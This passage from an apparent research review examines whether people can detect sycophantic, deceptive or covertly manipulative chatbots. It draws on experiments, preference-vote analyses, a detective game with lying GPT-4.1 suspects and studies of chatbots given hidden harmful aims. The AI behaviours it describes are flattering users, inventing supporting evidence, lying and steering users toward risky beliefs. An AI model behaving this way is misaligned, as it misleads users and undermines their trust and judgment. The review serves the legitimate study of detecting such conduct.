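This shows that some people mistake sycophancy for objectivity, but not that the two groups found their chatbots equally objective, because more than nine in ten people didn't raise the subject. If 70% of one group thought their chatbot was objective and a tenth of those said so, while 40% of the other group thought so and a fifth of those said so, 7% and 8% of the reflections would mention it, despite a 30-point gap in opinion. People may well be more likely to mention a chatbot's fairness when it has just told them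 they were wrong. The count also leaves out anyone who complained that the chatbot was taking their side. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their views on a subject such as gun control, then talked to a chatbot with no special instructions, one that validated their beliefs or one that challenged them.

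Participants reacted strongly to the difference between the chatbots, although Rathje and colleagues call the result "blindness to sycophantic AI". Both chatbots had instructions to take a side, but people saw bias only in the one that disagreed with them. If asked which chatbot was more biased, many would probably have picked the disagreeable one with confidence. A tester who counted the sycophantic one as the right answer might then have recorded a score below 50%, even though participants could tell the chatbots apart very well.

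Whether people notice sycophancy may also depend on what they are used to. Cheng and colleagues fed the conversations from their live experiment to the standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, and found that these endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic version did. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule with an AI's help. The model hindered them and inflated their confidence about as much when it behaved as it ordinarily does as when it was explicitly told to be sycophantic. If the chatbots of the time were already this agreeable, people would have seen a sycophantic one as normal and noticed one that challenged them.

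### Readers with a checklist

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people can recognise sycophancy. It presents a questionnaire of eight statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. Some concern agreement, such as whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions. Others concern flattery and eagerness to please, and two concern enthusiasm.

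In the study that established the scale, 291 people rated sycophantic chatbots 4.09 on average and less sycophantic ones 2.70, a difference with a Cohen's d of 2.32. Like d′, Cohen's d expresses a distance in units of spread, here the spread of the ratings. At a d of 2.32, a randomly chosen rating of a sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. A second study, with 295 people and different conversations, found a d of 1.57, which corresponds to 87%.

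Each of these raters read one conversation between somebody else and a chatbot, labelled A and B, and rated B. Rehani and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to people rating their own conversations, because sycophancy may be less visible to the person receiving it. Someone who thinks that what they said made sense may take the chatbot's agreement as a sign that it understood them.

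The task was also easier than recognising sycophancy usually is. The less sycophantic chatbots had instructions to challenge the user, and two of the eight statements were about whether the chatbot had disagreed with the user or questioned their assumptions. A reader could tell the chatbots apart on those statements by looking for disagreement, without judging whether it was warranted. But d was still 1.85 on the flattery statements in the first study, so the readers weren't relying on disagreement alone.

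### Why the results differ

| Study | Whose views were at stake | What the less sycophantic chatbot did | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Their own | Corrected mistakes | Describe any differences | 7 of 24 described the sycophancy |
| Cheng and colleagues | Their own | Treated them as in the wrong | Write down their impressions | 7% and 8% called the chatbot objective |
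| Rathje and colleagues | Their own | Challenged their beliefs | Judge the chatbot's bias | Only the disagreeable chatbot seemed biased |
| Rehani and colleagues | Somebody else's | Challenged the user | Rate eight specific statements | d of 2.32 and 1.57 |

The readers in the last row had three advantages over the students in the first. The chatbots they rated differed more obviously, they had a list of things to look for, and the chatbot was flattering somebody else. The readers had all three advantages at once, so comparing the two studies can't show which mattered most. Other details in the studies help separate their effects.

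The size of the difference clearly has some effect on whether people notice it. In the second study by Rehani and colleagues, the chatbots' average ratings differed by 1.17 points for conversations about moral questions but only 0.86 for personal ones, mainly because the less sycophantic chatbot seemed more sycophantic in personal conversations than in moral ones. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the political chatbots also differed plainly, with one agreeing with users and the other challenging them, and people still thought the sycophantic one was unbiased.

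There is good evidence that knowing what to look for helps. Before their experiment, Bo and colleagues asked an outside annotator with expertise in machine learning to compare the two chatbots' replies to the same mistaken questions. The annotator judged the sycophantic chatbot more validating in 77% of cases and the other in 3%, and saw no difference in the rest. If ties count as half correct, this is equivalent to 87% accuracy in a two-alternative forced choice, or a d′ of about 1.6. So the difference that most students failed to describe was obvious to someone who was looking for it, could see both replies to the same question and didn't share the mistaken belief. However, this was only one person, who had more expertise than the students.

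The annotator also found the sycophantic chatbot more validating on 63% of the questions that contained no mistake, and the other chatbot more validating on 3%. The two were supposed to behave alike on these questions, so the students may have had more clues than the researchers intended.

Specific questions may also help people notice flattery directed at themselves. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. The researchers used participants' perceptions as one check that each AI had behaved as intended, and the check passed. Participants could apparently notice sycophancy when asked about it, even though the other AI was merely neutral.

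Having their own views at stake seems to affect how people interpret a difference more than whether they perceive it. The best evidence comes from the political experiments, where people noticed one-sidedness only when it went against them. Trust follows a similar pattern. The readers trusted a chatbot less the more flattery and eagerness to please they saw in it, but people who discussed their own conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' chatbots trusted the sycophantic version more. A direct test would have each user and a stranger rate the same conversation on the same statements. The stranger wouldn't necessarily do better, since people who held conversations were better at telling humans from AI than people who only read them.

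Some users notice sycophancy in their own conversations without a researcher's help. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users recognised sycophancy from stock praise for ordinary questions. Others tested for it by proposing a bad business idea to see whether the chatbot would object, or by pretending to be a different person. They also put the same prompt to rival chatbots and checked whether answers changed with the wording of the question. These tests gave them a comparison that the students in the debugging experiment had no chance to make.

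The posts can't show how commonly users notice sycophancy, because the researchers searched for words related to it, and people who notice nothing don't write about it. No one checked whether the users were right, either. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that the versions after May were overly agreeable. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update for excessive sycophancy.

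### Does a warning help?

Warning people about sycophancy should protect them if they notice more when they know what to look for. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, so any failure comes from the evidence she receives and what she assumes about its source.

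The user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each claim with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
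3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated and inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two real facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

A simulated user who knows nothing about sycophancy treats every reply as an honest random fact. Each reply multiplies her odds for the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Since 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130, she becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. It almost never occurred within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but it occurred in half of the simulated conversations with an always sycophantic one, because that chatbot reinforced whichever opinion the user happened to voice early on.

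The warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic, so she has to estimate that rate, π, and the truth at the same time. Her main clue to π is how often the chatbot supports what she has just said. While she is undecided and voices each opinion equally often, an impartial chatbot will support her in 50% of rounds. A chatbot that is sycophantic 10% of the time will support her in 55%, which is very hard to tell apart from an impartial one in a short conversation. If it is sycophantic 80% of the time, it will support her in 90% of rounds, and she will soon notice.

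The simulations support this. The warning greatly reduced the number of spirals at every level of sycophancy, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, warned users still spiralled significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot. The rate fell from 0.6 upwards because warned users quickly detected the sycophancy and stopped believing the chatbot. In the model, moderately sycophantic chatbots are therefore the most dangerous for warned users.

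Restricting the chatbot to true facts left the warned user worse off, though it helped the unwarned one. A chatbot that can't invent evidence sometimes has nothing agreeable to report. If it tries to please in 80% of rounds, it supports an undecided user in only about 69% of all rounds, compared with 90% for a chatbot that makes things up. Its sycophancy is therefore harder to detect, and the user keeps trusting a biased selection of facts.

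Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That is reasonable for someone who relies on the chatbot alone, since nobody weighs evidence so exactly. But the simulated user can't look anything up, ask a friend or try another chatbot, and those are some of the ways the Reddit users caught theirs.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people. Everyone talked to the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own life. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner above the chat saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a banner adding that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth saw this warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

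The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings made the chatbot seem only slightly less objective (d = −0.11). A randomly chosen warned participant would rate the chatbot as less objective than a randomly chosen unwarned participant would about 53% of the time. Trust fell by similarly small amounts, and warned participants felt just as understood and cared for as unwarned ones.

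The warnings did not reliably change how right people thought they were in their own conflicts. Self-rated rightness fell by a d of 0.08 with the shorter warning and 0.09 with the longer one, and neither change was statistically significant. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The data are compatible with reductions of up to about 0.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit slightly above that threshold. Even that would be small next to the effect of the sycophancy itself, which moved the same rating by about a point.

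People may recognise flattery and still be influenced by it. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was being sycophantic but continued to believe what it told them.

The experiment also can't show whether the warnings made people better at detecting sycophancy or just more suspicious of chatbots in general, because every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to show the same banner to people using a chatbot that isn't sycophantic. If the banner lowered their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by as much as it did in the experiment, it would be making people more suspicious without helping them tell which chatbots are sycophantic.

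## Do ratings and choices reveal a difference that users cannot name?

Companies can ask users to rate a chatbot, or to say which of two replies they prefer, without mentioning sycophancy. The answers could reveal a difference that users can't describe, because people can like one version better without knowing why. But this works only if most users prefer the same version. If half enjoy the flattery and half dislike it, the average stays the same even if they all notice it clearly.

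### Four versions of one model

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by changing only its instructions. They told the objective version to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. The default version got no extra instructions. They told the mildly sycophantic version to agree first and raise concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic version never to say the user was wrong.

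The researchers then tested the versions on published question sets. One of these, TruthfulQA, covers topics on which many people hold false beliefs. After each answer, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer.

| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge, no pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
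| Replies that accept the user's assumptions | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |

Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions and rated every conversation on five-point scales. They rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions on respect and satisfaction. None of the three ratings differed significantly between the default and the sycophantic versions. A company that relied on these ratings would reject the most accurate version, and would have no reason to prefer the default to a version that ends up wrong on nine out of ten questions when a user pushes back.

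The ratings don't show that people fail to notice a strongly sycophantic version. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on test questions, but the participants discussed matters of opinion, for three or four exchanges on average. The strongly sycophantic version had few chances to abandon correct facts, so its worst behaviour may hardly have appeared. Another 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of their final drafts.

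It is also unclear why people disliked the objective version. It was instructed to correct users directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, so people may have objected to its manner more than to its disagreement.

### What 50 people per group could miss

About 50 people rated each version. With two groups of that size and the usual 5% significance level, a test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least

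d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/50) = 0.56

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance and the 0.84 is z(0.80). A d of 0.56 is not subtle, since a randomly chosen rating of one version would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other about 65% of the time. Naveed and Fain also corrected for comparing six pairs of versions, which can raise the smallest detectable d to about 0.7, although collecting three ratings from each person lowers it somewhat.

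The published margins of error suggest that, before the correction, the experiment could reliably find rating differences of roughly 0.35 to 0.4 points. Subtracting the published comparisons from one another puts satisfaction with the strongly sycophantic version 0.12 points below the default. If that figure is about as precise as the others, true satisfaction could be anywhere from 0.4 points below the default to 0.15 points above it. The experiment may therefore have missed a moderate dislike of the strongly sycophantic version.

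### A choice of three chatbots

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it with three chatbots, labelled only as models A, B and C. The sycophantic one affirmed their views, another stayed neutral and the third challenged them. After three exchanges with each, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one.

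If nobody had perceived a difference, each chatbot would have received about a third of the choices, so many people must have perceived one, and quickly. They didn't necessarily recognise it as sycophancy. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say the chatbot they chose gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

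The appeal lasted in a longer experiment, in which people talked to one of the same three kinds of chatbot 12 times over three weeks. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than people who talked to the neutral or challenging one did. They also felt more understood as the weeks went by.

However, nobody in these experiments could choose an ordinary chatbot. The underlying model, GPT-4o, tends to validate people even when it isn't instructed to, so the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were therefore choosing a lot of affirmation over almost none.

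### When extra sycophancy lowered the ratings

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one and found that people slightly preferred the ordinary one. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest a sum, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or what tax somebody owed. Most of the decisions had money at stake. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

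The ordinary chatbot imitated products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had an added instruction to help people feel confident about their leaning. The ordinary chatbot supported the person's leaning in 62% of the arguments it raised, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Participants knew that chatbots might differ in style, but not how.

Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a choice that took effect for a small random share of them, though this difference was only marginally significant. All three differences are tiny. If usefulness ratings have a spread of about one point, a random rating of the ordinary version would beat a random rating of the more sycophantic one about 52%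 of the time. Such a small difference was detectable because the study had 10,000 conversations and each person rated both versions. The same people had a clearer preference between the underlying models, rating GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o.

Sycophancy barely changed people's ratings, but it had a much clearer effect on what they decided. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. With the more sycophantic version, they ended up only 0.03 closer, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

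Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together, despite its bias, because users expect chatbots to agree with them and discount the agreement, just as readers discount the praise in a job reference because nearly all references are positive. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people who use AI at least weekly closer together than those of less frequent users.

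Users can allow for sycophancy without being able to tell two chatbots apart, by discounting every chatbot's agreement by the same amount. If participants had recognised the additional sycophancy, they could have discounted that too, so its effect on their decisions suggests that many didn't recognise it. But the more sycophantic version also mentioned fewer facts, so even a user who fully recognised its sycophancy would have learned less from it.

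### Why people preferred sycophancy in some studies

| Study | Topic | Alternative to the sycophantic version | What people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Objective version | Sycophantic version |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Default | No detectable difference |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Personal situations | Neutral and challenging versions | Sycophantic version |
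| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decisions, mostly for money | Default | Default, very slightly |

The studies probably disagree mostly because they compared sycophantic chatbots with different alternatives. Sycophantic chatbots did better than alternatives that were less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, but no better than the default. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues fits this pattern, since people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more than a version that treated them as being in the wrong. The two comparisons with the default don't contradict each other, because Naveed and Fain would have needed around 30 times as many participants to detect a difference of 0.07 points.

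These results suggest that approval rises as a chatbot becomes more agreeable, then levels off or falls slightly around the level people are used to. That level is already high. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. If approval does peak like this, ratings may not distinguish a chatbot that is slightly too blunt from one that is far too flattering.

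The task probably matters too. Someone who wants sympathy may count being understood as a large part of a good answer, while someone paid to estimate a tax bill mostly needs information. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects in subjects closer to people's identities, such as politics.

The size of the change in sycophancy is harder to assess. Conlon and Schwardmann made a moderate change and measured it in the conversations themselves. Naveed and Fain's change looks enormous on test questions, but it may have been much smaller in the discussions that people rated. No experiment has varied the alternative, the task and the amount of sycophancy separately, so this way of reconciling the results is still partly a guess.

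People also seem to reward sycophancy slightly in ordinary conversations. In HUMAINE, a project run by the research recruitment company Prolific, participants talk to two unnamed models about anything they like and choose a winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers about 50,000 votes that picked a winner, across 51 models. After adjusting for each model's overall strength, the more sycophantic side had 12% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation of difference in sycophancy. If the two sides were otherwise even, a difference of one standard deviation would let the more sycophantic side win about 53% of the time. An AI model scored the sycophancy, and nobody varied it experimentally, so other features of the conversations could explain part of the effect.

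### What a 50–50 vote means

Suppose people compare a chatbot with a more sycophantic version of it, without knowing which is which, and the vote is an even split. Perhaps nobody saw a difference. Perhaps everybody did, and half of them liked the more sycophantic version. The vote share is

share of votes = ½ × (share who see no difference) + (share who see one) × (share of those who prefer the sycophantic version)

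This equals 50% if nobody sees a difference, and also if everybody does but they disagree about which version is better.

To separate the two cases, testers can ask the protocol's forced-choice question, "Which assistant agrees more readily when the user is wrong?", which has a right answer. They should ask it after the preference question so that it doesn't influence the vote.

Testers can also repeat the vote with new replies from the same two models. People who are guessing will make the same choice about half the time, while people with real but opposing tastes will be more consistent. Suppose that every judge correctly identifies the more sycophantic version 80% of the time, a d′ of about 1.2, and that half the panel always votes for the version that seems more sycophantic while the other half votes against it:

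| | Nobody sees a difference | Judges see it and disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the sycophantic version | 50% | 50% |
| Same choice in a second vote | 50% | 68% |
| Correct answers to the follow-up question | 50% | 80% |

The 68% figure is 0.8² + 0.2², the chance that a judge sees the versions the same way both times, rightly or wrongly. The follow-up question separates the two cases more clearly and is specific to sycophancy, whereas people might vote consistently because they like one model's shorter sentences.

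In August 2025, a website let people compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had reduced sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6% in GPT-5, yet only a slight majority of the users who posted their results had preferred it. Many technical users favoured GPT-5 for being direct and accurate, while people who wanted emotional support or creative help often favoured GPT-4o. Users seem to have perceived a difference and disagreed about which model was better, but the evidence is weak because they chose whether to post, and those with a striking result or a strong opinion may have been keener to do so.

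The site's records could have answered this question. Each visitor voted in 5, 10 or 20 rounds. Someone who guesses in all 20 rounds has about a 4% chance of picking the same model 15 or more times. If far more than 4% of the visitors who voted in 20 rounds did so, with some favouring each model, then people were seeing a difference but disagreeing about which model they preferred.

A small vote can also come out even by chance when most people have a preference. Lee estimates that detecting a 56–44 preference with 90% power takes about 730 decisive votes.

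### Ties and close calls

Visitors to the voting site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, can pick either reply, declare a tie or say that both are bad, according to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). A natural reading of a tie is that the two models are about equally good.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on three sets of votes from the site, in which 30% to 40% of the contests were ties. Models with similar ratings tied hardly more often than models with very different ones. The type of question mattered more. Ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, presumably because both models gave the same correct answer. When the researchers stopped ties from changing the models' ratings, the ratings predicted later results slightly better. Lee, however,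 found more ties between models whose decisive votes were close to even, so ties may still contain some information about the models. Even so, a sycophantic model and an honest one will often tie if users ask only easy factual questions, such as the names of capital cities.

Ties also depend on the voter. Prolific found that a person's earlier votes help predict whether they will call a tie, but not which model they will choose. People differ in how large a difference they need to see before declaring a winner (their criterion, in signal detection terms), so a more cautious panel will produce more ties.

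When people do pick a winner, their reasons can be hard to recover. Prolific tried to predict their choices from measurable features of the conversations, including length, sycophancy and quality scores from an AI model. Its predictions were right at most 66% of the time, and various other methods barely helped. Most of the difficulty came from close calls, where the two models did about equally well on everything Prolific measured. In these cases, people may have chosen almost at random, or they may have had stable reasons that Prolific didn't measure, such as whether the advice suited their circumstances. Prolific plans to show the same people the same comparisons twice, which would help separate these explanations.

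HUMAINE also asks people to compare the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust and ethics. The answers add less information than four independent measures would, because people who like a model tend to favour it on everything. A single underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in the answers. This figure measures something different from Prolific's 66% limit on prediction, since random guessing would explain none of the variation but still predict half of the votes. Prolific nevertheless thinks the two figures are probably close for a reason.

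The separate questions are still useful because they reveal trade-offs that the overall vote alone would hide. In about 17% of decisive votes, people chose one model overall but preferred the other on at least one of the four qualities. Some, for example, trusted the losing model more.

### Votes that depend on presentation

Even when users clearly prefer one model, their reasons may have nothing to do with the misbehaviour. LMSYS (2024) designed Chatbot Arena's style control to adjust only for length and formatting. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and models known for their expressive style fell in the rankings after the adjustment. Arena warns that positive replies may also have been better in other ways. Tone also overlaps with sycophancy, so some voters may have been rewarding flattery.

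*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest recent analysis, studied 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations from a voting site run by the French government. With other measured features held constant, a standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, and a standard deviation more variety in vocabulary with 17% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, that means winning about 53% and 54% of the time. Small effects like these add up over many votes, and adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

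The adjusted rankings did not match independent measures of ability any better than the raw ones. Adjusting for features such as length can remove real differences between models as well as bias, because these features are partly signs of quality. A longer answer, for example, may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

Longer replies win more often in some studies but not in others. In the French data, the odds of winning rose 8% with each standard deviation of length, while in HUMAINE longer replies had slightly lower odds than shorter ones. In *SocialArena* (2026), where judges compared short role-playing replies and had to justify every choice, the longer reply won 51% of the time. Some of the variation may come from how carefully people read. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French site, warns that some visitors may not read both replies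 properly and may go by length, tone or formatting.

In a test of sycophancy, presentation can therefore hide a preference as well as create one. If people mildly dislike a model's flattery but like its clear layout, the two preferences can cancel out and produce an even vote, even though people noticed both features.

### The reasons people give

Voters' explanations of their choices may not reliably show what they noticed. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people repeatedly chose the better of two AI replies and then explained why on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. People noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps.

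Many participants then justified a choice they hadn't made. One had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page instead showed the reply that the participant had rejected, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment makes stated reasons poor evidence of what people perceived. Someone who says that a chatbot "understood me best" may be describing what drew them to it, or may have come up with the explanation when asked. But the original choices weren't necessarily random. Participants may have missed the swap because they could no longer see the two replies side by side, and many pairs were probably close in quality. Some explanations also fitted the reply the person had really chosen, which suggests that they remembered something of it without noticing the swap.

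## Can people tell a deceptive model from a truthful one?

People who notice flattery may enjoy it, so their preferences are a poor guide to whether they noticed it. This is less of a problem with deception, because hardly anyone wants a chatbot to lie to them. Researchers can also set a test with a right answer by letting one copy of a model lie, keeping another truthful, and asking people which one is lying.

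### An interrogation game

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) tested this with *RogueAI*, a detective game that visitors to an Italian science festival played over three days. Each player reads about a crime and then asks two AI suspects up to four questions each. Both suspects run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The player knows that one of them may lie, and ends the game by choosing which one to shut down.

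In one story, somebody has sent an insulting message from the festival's email account. The deceptive copy is told that it sent the message and may lie about it, while the truthful copy is told that it was busy with routine checks and must never lie. Both are told to persuade the player to shut down the other one. Neither sees the other's conversation, and the game assigns the roles at random.

This is close to a pure two-alternative forced choice, so the player's criterion matters little. The main difference from a laboratory test is that players gather their own evidence, so someone who asks poor questions has less evidence to judge from.

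Players picked the deceptive copy in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6% (95% interval about 52% to 61%), which is slightly better than chance. Multiplying z(0.566) by √2 gives a d′ of about 0.24, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.41, which is below the range that food scientists call slight but perceptible. Under the guessing model, the same score would mean that about 13% of players could identify the liar and the rest guessed. Both intervals assume that the games were independent, but players could replay a story, so some may have contributed several games, which would make the result a little less certain.

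People are about equally bad at catching human liars. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tests language models as lie detectors, puts human accuracy at about 54% and notes that people tend to assume others are truthful. People in these studies usually judge one statement at a time, which is harder than comparing two suspects. For someone who favours neither verdict, 54% correct on single statements is a d′ of 0.20, so the two results are closer than they look as percentages.

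Players did best on the email story, at 59.9%. They scored 55.4% on a story about stolen bank passwords and 46.7% on one in which an AI villain impersonates a superhero. The differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the stories seem to differ in difficulty. In the bank story, for example, the truthful copy was shut down for an hour around the time of the theft, finds this embarrassing, and mentions it only if the player asks about that period. A player who takes this reluctance as a sign of guilt could easily accuse the wrong copy.

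### Questions that didn't help

Asking more questions didn't seem to help. The 39% of players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the overall average. However, players decided when to stop. Those who caught a suspect in an obvious contradiction probably stopped early, while those who kept asking may still have been unsure. To find out whether more questions help, the researchers would have to assign the number at random.

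In 37.1% of games, the player directly accused a suspect of lying or of committing the crime. These players were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for players who made no accusation. Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers had already made up their minds, and that the accusation gave the suspect a chance to deny it convincingly. Players may also have resorted to accusations when their other questions had revealed little. The evidence that accusations reduce accuracy is weak, because a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time and the researchers looked at several strategies.

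Other strategies worked no better. Players who asked about specific details, such as times or access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rest. In about two thirds of games, players asked both suspects similar questions, but players who were right did this only slightly more often than those who were wrong.

These strategies test whether a suspect's story is true, but players had almost no way to check. They had no logs to inspect or witnesses to call, so an invented alibi could sound as good as a real one. Someone using a chatbot at work can often check a claim against a document or a second source, so they might catch more lies than the players did.

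### Clues in the wording

The clues to the deceptive copy were more in its style than in its story. It used hedging words, such as the Italian for "perhaps" or "probably", in 29.8% of its replies, compared with 16.6% for the truthful copy. It also asked the player about three times as many questions, roughly one in every three replies. Its replies were slightly shorter, averaging 71 words against 75.

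Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to find the liar from these differences. It was right in 75.6% of games it hadn't been trained on, which is a d′ of about 1.0, four times the players' d′. The most useful clue was the questions suspects asked the player in return, followed by hedging. Simply accusing whichever suspect gave shorter answers was right 60.8% of the time, though its lead over the players is small enough to be due to chance.

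The comparison between the classifier and the players isn't entirely fair. The classifier learned from roughly 330 games for which it had the correct answers, all using the same model and the same few stories. The players had no training and learned who had lied only after they had chosen. A fairer comparison would let players study some games with the answers first, and would test the classifier on new stories and a different model.

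The researchers' instructions may also have created the best clue, which was that the deceptive copy answered questions with other questions. In all three stories, they told it to divert the conversation if the player asked about a particular incriminating detail, and asking a question back is an obvious way to do that. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise a model following this instruction, and it might do much worse with a model that had other reasons to deceive or simply stated falsehoods confidently.

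The model was also prompted to play a criminal in a fictional story, and it was allowed but not required to lie. In some games it may have told few lies, leaving players little to detect. A model that misleads a user about a real product or its own work may not hedge in the same way.

Still, the classifier's score shows that the replies contained much more evidence than the players used. Telling players to watch for hedging and deflected questions might therefore have raised their scores, though nobody has tested this.

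Giving people the classifier's verdict might help too, but they probably wouldn't make full use of it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people used advice from an AI lie detector to judge whether statements were deceptive. With an accurate detector, their judgments would have ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth 76% of the time (d′ of about 1.0), compared with 90% for the detector alone (d′ of about 1.8). People with a poor detector reached only 57%, so the accurate one probably helped, but the people who had it lost much of its advantage by overruling it.

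### When nobody warns the user

The festival's players knew that one suspect might be lying. An ordinary user has no such warning and must first become suspicious. Whether they do depends on their criterion as well as their sensitivity.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 1,035 people, who discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had secret instructions to pursue a harmful aim, such as encouraging risky investments. Others had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief it was promoting.

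Two trained annotators then read a small sample of the conversations. They chose the same label for the chatbot's tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, in only 55% of replies. But they could easily tell which chatbots had a hidden aim. On a five-point scale of how strongly the chatbot pursued one, they gave an average of 4.5 to the versions that had an aim and 1.4 to those that didn't. So people who are looking for manipulation can recognise it well even when they disagree about what to call it. The annotators had the advantage of reading somebody else's conversation and knowing what the study was about.

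In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) looked at what users themselves think. They adapted the harmful version of this chatbot, ran it on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and had 488 people ask it for advice. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others had DISARM, a tool that warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative, then marked manipulative passages and named a possible motive for them. Everyone rated the chatbot after the conversation, and rated its advice again after the researchers revealed its hidden aim.

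| Average rating, out of 7 | Without DISARM, before the reveal | Without DISARM, after the reveal | With DISARM, before the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | Not asked again | 3.51 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 |
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 |
| The advice was helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 |
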